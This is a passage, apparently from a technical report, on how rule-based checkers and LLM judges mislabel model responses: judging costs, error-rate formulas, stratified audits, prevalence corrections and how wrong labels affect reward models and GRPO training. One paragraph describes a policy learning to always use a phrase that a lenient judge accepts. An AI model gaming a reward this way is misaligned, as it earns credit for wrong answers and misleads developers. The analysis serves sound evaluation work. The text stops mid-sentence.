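Sending the judge only the responses that the checker rejects saves many judge calls on easy problems but very few on hard ones. When 10% of responses are correct, it saves only 9% of the calls, and 99% of the responses the judge receives are wrong.

Many responses in a pool end in the same answer, so developers can reduce the number of judge calls further by having the judge assess each distinct answer only once. If 64 responses contain 13 different final answers, a judge that sees only final answers needs to give at most 13 verdicts, which software can copy to the other responses. A wrong verdict then mislabels every response with that answer. Copying verdicts doesn't work if the judge reads whole responses, since each one is different.

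### Tokens and prices

The length of each input and verdict affects a judge's total token use as much as the number of verdicts does. Suppose a developer labels 800,000 responses, as in OpenR1-Math, and sends half of them to the judge. A prompt like TinyV's, with a typical question and two short answers, is roughly 250 tokens long. The small reasoning model that Huang and colleagues used wrote about 300 tokens to decide that 45° equals π/4. A judge that reads whole responses from a reasoning model may have to process about 6,000 tokens per verdict.

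Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the table uses illustrative prices of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written for a small judge, and $2 and $10 for a large one. The token counts are also estimates.

| What the judge reads and writes | Tokens read | Tokens written | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers, one-word verdict | 100 million | 0.4 million | $10 | $204 |
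| Question and two answers, 300 tokens of reasoning | 100 million | 120 million | $58 | $1,400 |
| Question, reference and whole response, brief explanation | 2.5 billion | 32 million | $263 | $5,320 |

Sending the judge only the final answer cuts its input by a factor of 25 but passes on any extraction errors. One compromise is to send the whole response only when the parser finds no answer or falls back on the last number.

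### Judging compared with generation

For long responses from a large model, even the most expensive option in the table is cheap next to the cost of writing them. Hugging Face generated about 25 responses per hour for each H100, a data-centre processor made by NVIDIA. At that rate, 800,000 responses take

800,000 / 25 = 32,000 H100-hours,

or about two and a half days on the project's 512 processors. An earlier set-up managed only 15 responses per hour, which would have required about 53,000 H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, the faster set-up would cost $64,000. The most expensive judging in the table would add about 8% to that, and the cheapest almost nothing.

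The comparison also works without prices. If the judge writes v tokens per verdict, the responses average r tokens, and each token from the judge costs k times as much as one from the generating model, then

judging cost / generation cost ≈ s × (v / r) × k.

This leaves out the compute for reading the judge's input, which is small when the judge receives only the final answers. If responses are 6,000 tokens long, half of them go to the judge, verdicts are 300 tokens long, and each token takes the same compute, judging adds 2.5% to the compute for generating the responses. For OpenR1-Math, that would be 800 H100-hours.

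Judging can cost much more than generation when a small model writes short responses and a large model judges them. If responses average 500 tokens and the judge costs 20 times as much per token, the formula gives 0.5 × (300 / 500) × 20 = 6, so judging costs six times as much as generation. A one-word verdict makes the judge's output cost negligible, but the cost of reading the prompt remains.

Overheads during reinforcement learning can be higher than these token counts suggest, because processors may sit idle while the last few verdicts finish. Huang and colleagues used 32 H100s for about three days per run, or roughly 2,300 H100-hours. If that total includes the judge's time, the 25.7% overhead accounts for about 470 of those hours. TinyV's 6% overhead comes from different hardware and training settings, so one-word verdicts may not fully explain why it is lower.

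### Judging only a sample

A developer who isn't sure that a full review is worthwhile can first estimate how many correct responses the checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends only about 10% of rejections to a small judge to estimate the checker's false negative rate. A training method can then account for that rate, but the labels outside the sample stay unchanged.

Suppose the checker accepts 400,000 responses and rejects 400,000, and a judge accepts 4,000 of 40,000 sampled rejections. Scaling this up to all 400,000 rejections gives an estimated 40,000 missed correct responses. If nearly all of the checker's acceptances are right, the estimate of b₁ is 40,000 / 440,000, or about 9%.

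The estimate depends on the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly accepts 4% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, about 1,500 of the 4,000 responses it accepted are incorrect. The sample then contains about 2,800 correct responses, and the checker's false negative rate is closer to 6.5%. To make this correction, someone has to read enough of the judge's verdicts, including rejections, to measure both error rates.

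## From error rates to the share of wrong labels

To judge a set of labels, a developer needs to know what share of the "correct" labels and what share of the "incorrect" labels are wrong. Both shares depend on the base rate p as well as the error rates a and b.

Of N responses, Np are really correct, and the checker accepts a share 1 − b of those. It also accepts a share a of the N(1 − p) incorrect responses. Dividing the wrong acceptances by all acceptances gives the share of "correct" labels that are wrong:

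u = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p(1 − b)].

The same count for rejections gives the share of "incorrect" labels that are wrong:

v = pb / [pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

The table uses a = 2% and b = 5%. Its last column applies to pairs of responses.

| Base rate p | "Correct" labels that are wrong | "Incorrect" labels that are wrong | All labels that are wrong | Pairs with both labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
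| 5% | 28.6% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 71% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 91% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 16.9% | 4.4% | 83% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 49.2% | 4.9% | 51% |

At a base rate of 5%, 1,000 responses include 50 correct ones, of which the checker accepts 47.5 on average. It also accepts 19 of the 950 incorrect ones, so about 29% of the "correct" labels (19 of 66.5) are wrong. At a base rate of 95%, it rejects 47.5 of the 950 correct responses and 49 of the 50 incorrect ones, so nearly half of the "incorrect" labels are wrong. The checker is more than 95% accurate in every row, but errors make up a larger share of the labels for the rarer class. The false positive rate therefore matters most on hard prompts, and the false negative rate matters most on easy ones.

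### Pairs of responses

For a reward model that learns from correct-incorrect pairs, both labels in a pair have to be right. If the checker's errors are independent, this happens with probability

(1 − u)(1 − v) = p(1 − p)(1 − a)(1 − b) / [q(1 − q)],

where q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a is the share of responses that the checker labels correct.

Very few pairs are reversed, because both labels must be wrong for that to happen. The probability is uv, which is about 0.1% or less in every row. Nearly all the bad pairs contain two correct responses or two incorrect ones. At a base rate of 95%, about half of the pairs contain two correct responses, and the only consistent difference between them may be a notation that the checker couldn't parse.

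The average base rate of a whole set can hide this. If half of the prompts have a base rate of 5% and half have 95%, only about 60% of the pairs are sound, because each pair comes from a single prompt and the top and bottom rows of the table apply. The middle row, for the average base rate of 50%, would give 93%.

### How filtering concentrates errors

Suppose a model answers an easy prompt correctly 16 times out of 16, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct responses. If the errors are independent, the checker accepts all 16 with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. The other 56% of the time, the pool has mixed labels, so a filter that drops one-sided pools keeps it, even though every response labelled incorrect is actually correct. Similarly, if the checker wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect responses (a = 2%), a pool of 16 incorrect responses gets mixed labels 28% of the time, and every response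 labelled correct is actually incorrect.

The table follows 1,000 prompts with 16 responses each through such a filter.

| Prompts | Number | Kept as mixed | Wrong labels before filtering | Wrong labels after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 400 | 224 | 320 | 320 |
| Solved half the time | 300 | 300 | 168 | 168 |
| Never solved | 300 | 83 | 96 | 96 |
| Total | 1,000 | 607 | 584 | 584 |

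The filter removes 39% of the prompts but almost none of the wrong labels, so the share of labels that are wrong rises from 3.7% to 6.0%. Half of the remaining prompts have no real contrast between their responses. Requiring at least two responses with each label reduces that share to 23%, because it keeps only 19% of the always-solved prompts and 4% of the never-solved ones.

False negatives also make filters discard useful prompts. In the *TinyV* experiments on 5,000 hard questions, the rule-based checker found no correct response for about half of the prompts early in training. When *TinyV* rechecked the responses with language models, only 35% of the prompts had no correct response. A filter using the checker's labels would therefore have dropped many prompts on which the model had succeeded at least once.

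Programming tasks have the same problem. In SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks, hidden tests determine whether a model's fix is correct. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used language models to audit these tests. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that they had run and that followed the task description. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight tries had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

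Dropping the tasks the model never solved would remove 57 of the 142 faulty tasks, but those 57 produced almost no mixed groups of responses during training. The filter would keep the other 85, which the model sometimes solved and which supplied 19.5% of the mixed groups. Zhang and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the distinct fixes that passed the tests were wrong. This share stayed between 19% and 36% regardless of how often the model passed the task. If the false positive rate were the same for every task, the share would have fallen towards zero on the easiest ones, so some tasks must have had much looser tests than others.

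A filter that looks for hard questions also collects questions with wrong reference answers, which look hard. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a set of photographs whose labels people have checked again. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c the share of mislabelled images that survive a filter, and f the share of all images that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

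πc / f.

Of all the labels, 11.1% were wrong, but among the 3.8% of images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% were. This implies that about 21% of the mislabelled images were in that group, compared with about 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones. Answer keys in mathematics usually have fewer errors than ImageNet, but if problems were selected at the same rates, even an answer key with 2% wrong references would have about 20% wrong among the selected problems.

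*Magistral* (2025) describes a filter with an extra step for catching wrong reference answers. The developers sampled 16 responses per problem and dropped the problems that were easiest or never solved. They then dropped problems where most responses agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference. This second step catches wrong references that a few responses happen to match. It also removes good problems when the model consistently makes the same mistake, or when the checker can't match a correct majority answer with the reference.

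### Errors that cluster by prompt

The 56% figure assumes that the checker's errors on one prompt are independent. The clustered rejections in the *TinyV* audit suggest that they often aren't. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used a small Qwen2.5 model to sample eight responses to each of 24,998 mathematics prompts. The intraclass correlation of checker errors, ρ, was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56). This correlation is 0 when errors on one prompt are no more alike than errors on different prompts, and 1 when the checker is wrong on either all of a prompt's responses or none of them.

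For k responses to one prompt, the number of independent responses that would give as much information about the error rate is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.70.

This is the same formula that gave about two effective votes for Kohli's nine judges, applied here to responses. Checking more responses to the same prompt barely helps, because the formula's result can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.9.

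The clustering depends on the form of the answer. Xin found a correlation of about 0.7 for square roots and for intervals, 0.47 for fractions, 0.09 for stray whitespace and nearly zero for units. That makes sense if whitespace varies from one response to the next, while an interval that the checker can't compare affects every response that gives it.

The correlation of 0.53 may be too high for checker errors. Xin calculated it from the checkers' verdicts and the stored references, without human labels, and it is unclear how the calculation separates checker errors from models' wrong answers, which also cluster by prompt. Xin also warns that differences in difficulty between prompts could produce some of the correlation. This doesn't matter for planning an audit, because the responses repeat information whatever the cause. With a correlation of 0.3, eight responses to the same prompt would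 be worth 2.6 independent ones, and with 0.1, 4.7.

Clustering also changes what a filter does. Suppose false negatives follow a beta-binomial model, a standard choice in which each prompt has its own error rate, with an average rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.53 between responses to the same prompt. An easy prompt with 16 correct responses then looks mixed only 14% of the time, compared with 56% if errors are independent, but each pool that looks mixed has about five wrong labels instead of one or two. Requiring at least two responses labelled correct and two labelled incorrect reduces the 14% only to 10%, whereas with independent errors it reduces the 56% to 19%.

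### Auditing a labelled set

Measuring a and b requires people to decide which responses in a sample are really correct. They should check the reference as well, because they can't detect its errors if they assume it is correct.

The sample has to include both responses that the checker accepted and responses that it rejected. Reading only rejections gives v but not b. Reading only the responses on which a checker and a judge disagree, as in Principia VerifyBench, isn't enough either. Medical researchers once evaluated diagnostic tests similarly, by retesting only patients whose results conflicted. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that this method is not generally recommended because its estimates are biased.

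A better design divides the responses into groups by verdict and draws a random sample from each. Suppose a rule-based checker labels 100,000 responses, and a judge reviews the ones the checker rejects. People then read 300 responses from each of the three verdict groups.

| Group | Responses | Correct, of 300 read | Estimated correct | Estimated incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 40,000 | 297 | 39,600 | 400 |
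| Disputed: checker rejected, judge accepted | 5,000 | 240 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected by both | 55,000 | 3 | 550 | 54,450 |
| Total | 100,000 | 540 | 44,150 | 55,850 |

For the checker alone, a is 400 / 55,850, or 0.7%, and b is 4,550 / 44,150, or 10.3%. If responses the judge accepts count as correct, a rises to 2.5% and b falls to 1.2%.

The estimates depend on scaling each group up to its full size. In the raw sample, the checker rejected 243 of the 540 correct responses, which would put b at 45%, far too high because the sample deliberately contains many disputed responses. The general rule is to weight each response by one divided by its chance of selection. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes a similar audit of three language models that classified texts as research or not. The researchers sorted the texts into six groups by the models' votes, sampled from each group with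 known chances of selection, and weighted the human labels accordingly.

The groups can come from a poor judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) forms them from a model's stated confidence, and explains that the random sampling and the weights make the estimate valid however unreliable that confidence is. A poor grouping only makes the estimate less precise.

Most of the uncertainty comes from small counts in a large group. People found 3 correct responses among 300 that the checker and the judge had both rejected. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 0.3% to 2.9%, or roughly 190 to 1,600 of the group's 55,000 responses. The combination's false negative rate could therefore be from 0.4% to 3.5%, even if the other groups' figures are exact. Reading 1,200 responses from this group and finding 12 correct ones would narrow that range to 0.7–2.1%.

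A textbook rule divides the reading between groups by making each sample proportional to the group's size times √[s(1 − s)], where s is the share of the group's responses that are correct. At this example's base rate, reading 900 responses would mean about 310 accepted, 160 disputed and 430 rejected. The disputed responses get 17% of the reading although they are 5% of the total, but most of the reading still goes to the large groups. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly recommends fewer human reviews where a judge is reliable, and finds that this saves the most when reliability differs widely between groups.

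Each response in the sample should preferably come from a different prompt. With Xin's correlation, reading eight responses to each of 100 prompts gives about as much information as reading 170 independent responses. If b is 10% and all the responses are correct, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 800 responses to 800 prompts. When an audit includes several responses per prompt, the interval should be computed by resampling whole prompts, because treating the responses as independent would make it much too narrow.

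Human labels can also be wrong. Xin had people label 5,556 responses, sampled by answer form and by whether the checkers all accepted, all rejected or disagreed. Two people labelled the same 200 of these responses and agreed on every one. Xin considers this suspiciously good for a task with ambiguous cases and recommends repeating the comparison with stricter separation between the labellers.

### Correcting an observed share

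Once a and b are known, a developer can estimate the base rate of a much larger set that nobody has read. The share that the checker labels correct is

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b),

and solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges, and one of its examples is a judge with a = 30% and b = 10%. If this judge labels 54% of responses correct, the corrected share is (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 40%. The uncorrected share is too high when p is below a / (a + b), which is 75% for this judge, and too low when p is above it. The uncorrected share also understates differences between models. If a better model raises p from 40% to 50%, the share the judge labels correct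 rises only from 54% to 60%.

The corrected share has three sources of sampling error. If the judge labels n responses, and people have checked m₀ incorrect and m₁ correct ones to measure a and b, its variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + p²b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)².

Labelling more responses by machine reduces only the first term. With 100 human-checked responses of each kind and unlimited machine labels, the estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Reading 200 random responses and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 7 points, so this judge isn't worth using. With a = 2% and b = 5%, the corrected estimate has a margin of only 2.6 points.

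Lee and colleagues calculate that, if a and b are equal, both must be below about 15% for the correction to beat human reading alone, and its advantage is greatest when p is near 50%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough there, but GPT-4.1 mini was on another preference benchmark. Comparing an answer with a reference is usually easier than predicting a preference, so more judges should be accurate enough for that task.

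The interval must also allow for uncertainty in a and b. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly, and that several common alternatives treat the error rates as exactly known. Lee and colleagues use a later method that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples.

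Prediction-powered inference, which Kartáč and colleagues used to correct their extraction errors, doesn't need separate values for a and b. It takes the judge's result on the full set and subtracts the judge's average error in the human-checked sample. Suppose a judge labels 54% of a large set correct. In a random sample of 200, it labels 110 responses correct (55%), while people find 84 correct (42%). The judge's rate is 13 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 41%.

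Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that approaches zero if the judge is useless, leaving the ordinary estimate from human labels.

However, this method requires the human-checked sample to have the same base rate as the full set. Suppose Lee and colleagues' example judge labels a set with a base rate of 50%, but the human-checked sample came from harder prompts with a base rate of 25%. The judge overestimates the base rate by 20 points on the sample but only 10 points on the set, so the estimate is 40% instead of 50%. Rogan and Gladen's formula still gives 50% if a and b are the same in both. Most versions of the method also assume a fixed sampling plan, according to *Prediction-Powered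 LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), so the developer shouldn't choose which responses to check based on earlier results.

### When the correction misleads

The correction is meant for large groups of responses rather than single pools. With a = 2% and b = 5%, if the checker accepts all 16 responses in a pool, the corrected share is 105%, and if it accepts none, the corrected share is −2%. An impossible result on a large set suggests that the error rates were measured on a different kind of response.

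Dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies every error in q, a and b. If 1 − a − b is 0.1, the result can move by about 20 points when a is off by 2 points. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when 1 − a − b is zero, because the checker then accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often and its labels contain no information about p.

Error rates measured on average prompts can also be wrong for hard prompts. Suppose a checker with a = 2% labels 5% of the responses to hard prompts correct. With b = 10%, the corrected share is 3.4%. With b = 49.0%, the rate Gupta and Joshi cite for judges without references on the hardest problems, the corrected share is 6.1%.

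Measuring a and b on one model's responses and applying them to another's can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the labels uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen2.5 7B on university-level biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's responses, with 1 − a − b equal to 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The uncorrected labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 that excluded the true difference.

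Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an estimated difference close to zero, but the interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++, also with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. On mathematics questions, the judge's values of 1 − a − b for the two models were close enough that the difference could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9. Fiedler recommends reporting a, b and 1 − a − b with intervals for each model, and making weaker claims when 1 − a − b is low or differs between models.

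## What wrong labels do in training

The line that links a true share to an observed one also describes what a reward model learns from imperfect labels. Let η be the true probability that a response is correct, given everything the reward model can detect in its text. If the checker has the same error rates for every response, it labels this one correct with probability

(1 − b)η + a(1 − η) = a + (1 − a − b)η.

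An outcome reward model trained as a classifier learns to predict this noisy probability instead of η. The noisy probability rises with η if a + b is below 1, so with enough data the model ranks responses in the same order as it would with perfect labels.

With a = 2% and b = 5%, a response with η = 0.9 has an 86% chance of a "correct" label, and one with η = 0.1 has an 11% chance. With the lenient judge from the previous section (a = 30%, b = 10%), the figures are 84% and 36%. The order is the same, which is enough for picking the best of several responses, but the scores are no longer true probabilities of correctness. A developer who accepted every response scoring above 0.5 under the lenient judge would accept any response with η above one third.

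Training on pairs also preserves the order. Suppose two responses have probabilities n₁ and n₂ of being labelled "correct", and the labelling errors are independent. The first appears as the better response with probability n₁(1 − n₂), and the second with probability n₂(1 − n₁). The ideal score difference, first minus second, is log[n₁(1 − n₂) / (n₂(1 − n₁))], which is positive whenever n₁ is larger than n₂.

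Random errors still increase the number of labels needed for training. They shrink the difference in average label between a surely correct response and a surely wrong one from 1 to 1 − a − b, so detecting a given difference takes roughly 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many labels. This is about 16% more labels for the accurate checker and 2.8 times as many for the lenient judge. The result also assumes that the reward model learns general patterns, but a model that sees the same stored labels many times can memorise individual errors.

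### When errors follow style

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers written in digits and 60% of those written in words, and wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect answers in either format.

| Response | Chance that it is correct | Chance of a "correct" label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in words | 80% | 32% |
| Answer in digits | 40% | 39% |

The reward model that best predicts these labels scores the answer in digits higher, although that answer is half as likely to be right. Even an answer in words that is certain to be correct has only a 40% chance of being labelled "correct", about the same as an answer in digits with a 41% chance of being right. More data labelled the same way only reinforces this ranking.

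The overall error rates would look harmless. If a tenth of correct answers are in words, b averages 10.5%, and a + b is well below 1 for each format. The ranking fails because the two formats have different error rates.

Differences in a checker's strictness between prompts do less damage, because developers mostly compare responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, correct responses still score higher on average than incorrect ones as long as a + b is below 1. A wrong reference answer breaks this condition, because the checker then rejects every correct response and b is 100%.

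### Selecting examples with an older reward model

In AceMath, Liu and colleagues expected their rule-based checker to reject some correct answers because of notation, so they used an existing reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, to score the responses to each problem. They then drew training examples at random from the 14 highest-scoring responses labelled correct and the 14 lowest-scoring ones labelled incorrect. A correct response that the checker had rejected would probably score too high to be used as an incorrect example.

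The 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on these examples picked a right answer from eight candidates 67.41% of the time, compared with 67.07% when the training examples were selected at random. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of wrong labels, but the gain is small (0.34 points) and they report no spread across training runs. Starting from a different model had a slightly larger effect, 0.48 points.

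The gain may be small partly because this method can't remove errors where they are most concentrated. Suppose 53 of the 56 responses to an easy problem are correct and the checker rejects 5% of those. About six responses are then labelled incorrect, and half of those labels are wrong. With only six, all of them fall among the 14 lowest-scoring responses, so the method keeps them all. On a problem with 28 wrong responses, the method would probably exclude the one or two correct responses that the checker had rejected, but only about 5% of the "incorrect" labels on that problem were wrong to begin with.

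The selection can also pass on the older model's biases. If that model gives terse solutions low scores, few terse correct solutions reach the top 14 and many terse wrong ones fall in the bottom 14. The new model could then learn that terse solutions are wrong, even if every label is right. The selection also tends to drop convincing wrong solutions, which a reward model particularly needs to learn from, because they score high.

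Liu and colleagues didn't test for either problem. Their 72-billion-parameter reward model beat the older one on six of seven benchmarks, so it didn't just copy the older model, but it could still have learned some of its preferences. Comparing the two models' errors on correct responses in unusual styles would test this more directly.

### Pairs or single responses

Li and Zhu trained HSRM, their small reward model, in three ways on the same responses from Qwen3 1.7B. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a correct response outscores an incorrect one to the same problem, and the ranges are standard deviations across training runs.

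| Training method | GSM8K, best of 8 | GSM8K, ranking | MATH-500, best of 8 | MATH-500, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct–incorrect pairs | 85.93% ± 0.56 | 0.718 | 66.91% ± 0.89 | 0.620 |
| A complete order of all responses | 84.59% ± 1.41 | 0.694 | 66.69% ± 1.40 | 0.614 |
| One response at a time | 83.91% ± 0.45 | 0.687 | 66.57% ± 2.15 | 0.587 |

Pairs did clearly better than single responses on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. On the harder MATH-500, the difference in accuracy was well within the spread, though the ranking score also favoured pairs. Li and Zhu argue that pairs suit the task because a reward model that picks the best response only has to rank correct responses above incorrect ones. A complete order needlessly forces the model to rank correct responses against one another.

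All three methods used the same labels, so the comparison doesn't show which is least affected by labelling errors. Training on pairs could be more sensitive to these errors when one label is rare. Suppose a pool of 64 has 60 responses labelled correct and 4 labelled incorrect, and one of the 4 is mislabelled. That response is one of 64 terms when the model learns from single responses, but it appears in 60 of the 240 pairs, which carry a quarter of the pool's weight. Li and Zhu had labels from before and after their judge's review and could have compared the methods on both sets, but they report results only for the revised labels.

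### Flawed solutions labelled correct

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, added label errors on purpose. They studied a process reward model that learns from one label per solution. For each step t, the model estimates the probability pₜ that the solution contains an error by that point. It then combines these estimates into one probability for the whole solution,

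Σ wₜpₜ, with weights wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α).

A small α gives most of the weight to the step with the highest estimated error probability. With α = 0.2, step estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give an overall error probability of 0.87, with 96% of the weight on the last step. If the solution is flawed but labelled "correct", training mostly lowers the last step's estimate, which was rightly high.

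The researchers started with about 30,000 solutions that people had checked, half of which contained errors. They replaced some of the correct solutions with flawed ones but kept the label "correct". They then tested how well the model found the first faulty step in other solutions, using an F1 score that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

| Share of correct solutions replaced | Average F1 on four test sets | F1 on grade-school problems |
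|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.31 | 78.08 |
| 5% | 62.43 | 72.77 |
| 10% | 62.42 | 76.42 |
| 15% | 62.81 | 74.61 |
| 20% | 61.95 | 73.81 |

At the highest level, 3,000 of about 18,000 flawed solutions (about 17%) had the label "correct". The average score fell by only 2.4 points. Most of that drop appeared at the lowest level, and the grade-school scores moved up and down by several points, so chance probably explains much of the difference between levels.

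These errors are close to random, because any flawed solution could replace a correct one. But real solutions that reach right answers by faulty reasoning often share the same flaws, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. A model that always sees such a step labelled correct could learn to accept it, which Jia and colleagues didn't test. Their test also measures the ability to locate errors, rather than the ability to choose between whole responses.

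### Adding large numbers of weak labels

*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) used much less accurate labels. Its reward models learned to predict which of two chat responses people or GPT-4 preferred. The researchers kept a small share of the original labels and replaced others with guesses from simple rules, such as favouring the longer response, the one with more numbers or the one with more positive wording. A statistical model combined the rules' outputs.

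On a dataset of human preferences, the guesses were right 53% of the time. With at least 7,236 original labels from this dataset, adding guesses never helped. With 1,448 original labels, adding the 1,051 most confident guesses raised the reward model's F1 from 53.1% to 54.1%, and adding more lowered it. On a dataset of GPT-4's preferences, where the guesses were right 57% of the time, adding 1,890 guesses raised F1 from 61.3% to 63.4%, but adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.3%. Both gains come from the best of many settings tried on the same test data, so the real gains are probably smaller.

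If the errors were random, a label that is right 53% of the time would still carry a little information, since 1 − a − b would be 0.06. By the formula above, about 280 such labels would match one perfect label. But these errors follow length and wording, so a reward model can learn the rules behind them. The bad labels could also do harm simply by outnumbering the good ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

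A bias in the training labels can even raise the test score if the test labels share it. On a third set, with 989 original labels, adding 16,522 guessed labels raised F1 from 71.2% to 78.2%. People had preferred the longer response in about 70% of the cases where the length rule produced a label, so a reward model that had learned to favour length would do well on this test. The same can happen with correctness labels when one checker produces both the training labels and the test labels.

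### Using the labels as rewards

Most experiments with wrong correctness labels skip the reward model and use the labels as rewards. They commonly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how their rewards differ. If response i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

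where both the average and the standard deviation come from the responses to that prompt. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards are equal, the prompt teaches the policy nothing.

The noise formula also applies to GRPO, so correct responses receive higher rewards on average as long as a + b is below 1. As in training on pairs, a single wrong label can have a large effect. If eight responses are all incorrect and the checker accepts one, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each.

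A policy keeps generating new responses, while a reward model usually trains on a fixed set. Random errors are therefore less harmful to a policy, because it rarely sees the same error twice and has little chance to memorise it. Systematic errors can do more harm, because the policy produces more of whatever earns rewards.

In the earlier example, a correct answer earns a reward 40% of the time if it is written in words and 95% of the time if it is written in digits. A policy would learn to answer in digits, which does no harm if digits are acceptable. But a reward model trained on the same labels would keep giving low scores to correct answers written in words.

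False positives are more dangerous than false negatives. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct responses and 99% of wrong ones that contain a certain phrase. If only one wrong response in 1,000 contains the phrase at first, these responses add about 0.1 percentage points to the false positive rate. But the policy can get the most reward by always using the phrase. The error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor predictor of the error rate at the end.

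A reward model can spread a labelling error when a policy trains against its scores or a developer uses it to choose among very many responses, because both processes favour wrong responses that happen to score highly. It doesn't spread the error while it is learning from a fixed set.

### Random flips

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a mathematical analysis of GRPO in which the outcome of training depends on the sign of J = 1 − a − b. If J is positive, the share of wrong responses shrinks during training, and labelling errors mainly slow learning down. If J is zero, the share does not change systematically, and if J is negative, wrong responses come to dominate. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial labelling errors reproduced the boundary at J = 0.

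A policy that learns more slowly will still have lower accuracy if training stops early. If learning speed is proportional to J, a policy trained on labels with a = b = 20% needs about 1.7 times as much training to reach the same accuracy as one trained on perfect labels.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the loss on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems, each with three tests, and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for all the responses to a problem. They then tested the trained models on 90 other problems with correct test results.

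Without errors, the average reward late in training was 0.890. It stayed within 0.01 of that with up to 20% of the groups reversed, fell by 0.014 at 25% and by 0.020 at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018, so the loss there could be larger than 0.01. In a smaller check on multiple-choice science questions, reversing 30% made no visible difference, but that was a single training run.

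Reversing a whole group is an unusually mild kind of error. It turns each advantage Aᵢ into −Aᵢ. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is

(1 − e)Aᵢ − eAᵢ = (1 − 2e)Aᵢ,

which keeps the right sign as long as e is below one half. If all the responses in a group are equally good, reversing the group changes nothing, because the rewards are still equal.

Independent errors create differences where there are none. With right-or-wrong rewards and a 10% chance of flipping each label, a group of eight incorrect responses gets mixed labels 57% of the time. The policy then learns from differences that are pure chance. Plesner and colleagues also compared different patterns of error at the same 10% rate:

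| What each error reverses | Best average reward | Final average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| All tests, for all responses to a problem | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One test, for all responses to a problem | 0.893 | 0.881 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| One test, for one response | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Patterns of wrong labels that affected individual responses reduced performance by 0.02 to 0.03 by the end of training, while patterns shared by a whole group reduced it by almost nothing. Most patterns had only two training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but a second model gave broadly similar results.

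Real checkers also make errors that whole groups share, as when they can't read a form of answer, but these rarely reverse the labels, because the incorrect responses keep their 0s. Plesner and colleagues worked out what happens when one random draw decides whether to reject all the correct responses in a group and another decides whether to accept all the incorrect ones. For a group with both kinds of response, the possible results have these probabilities:

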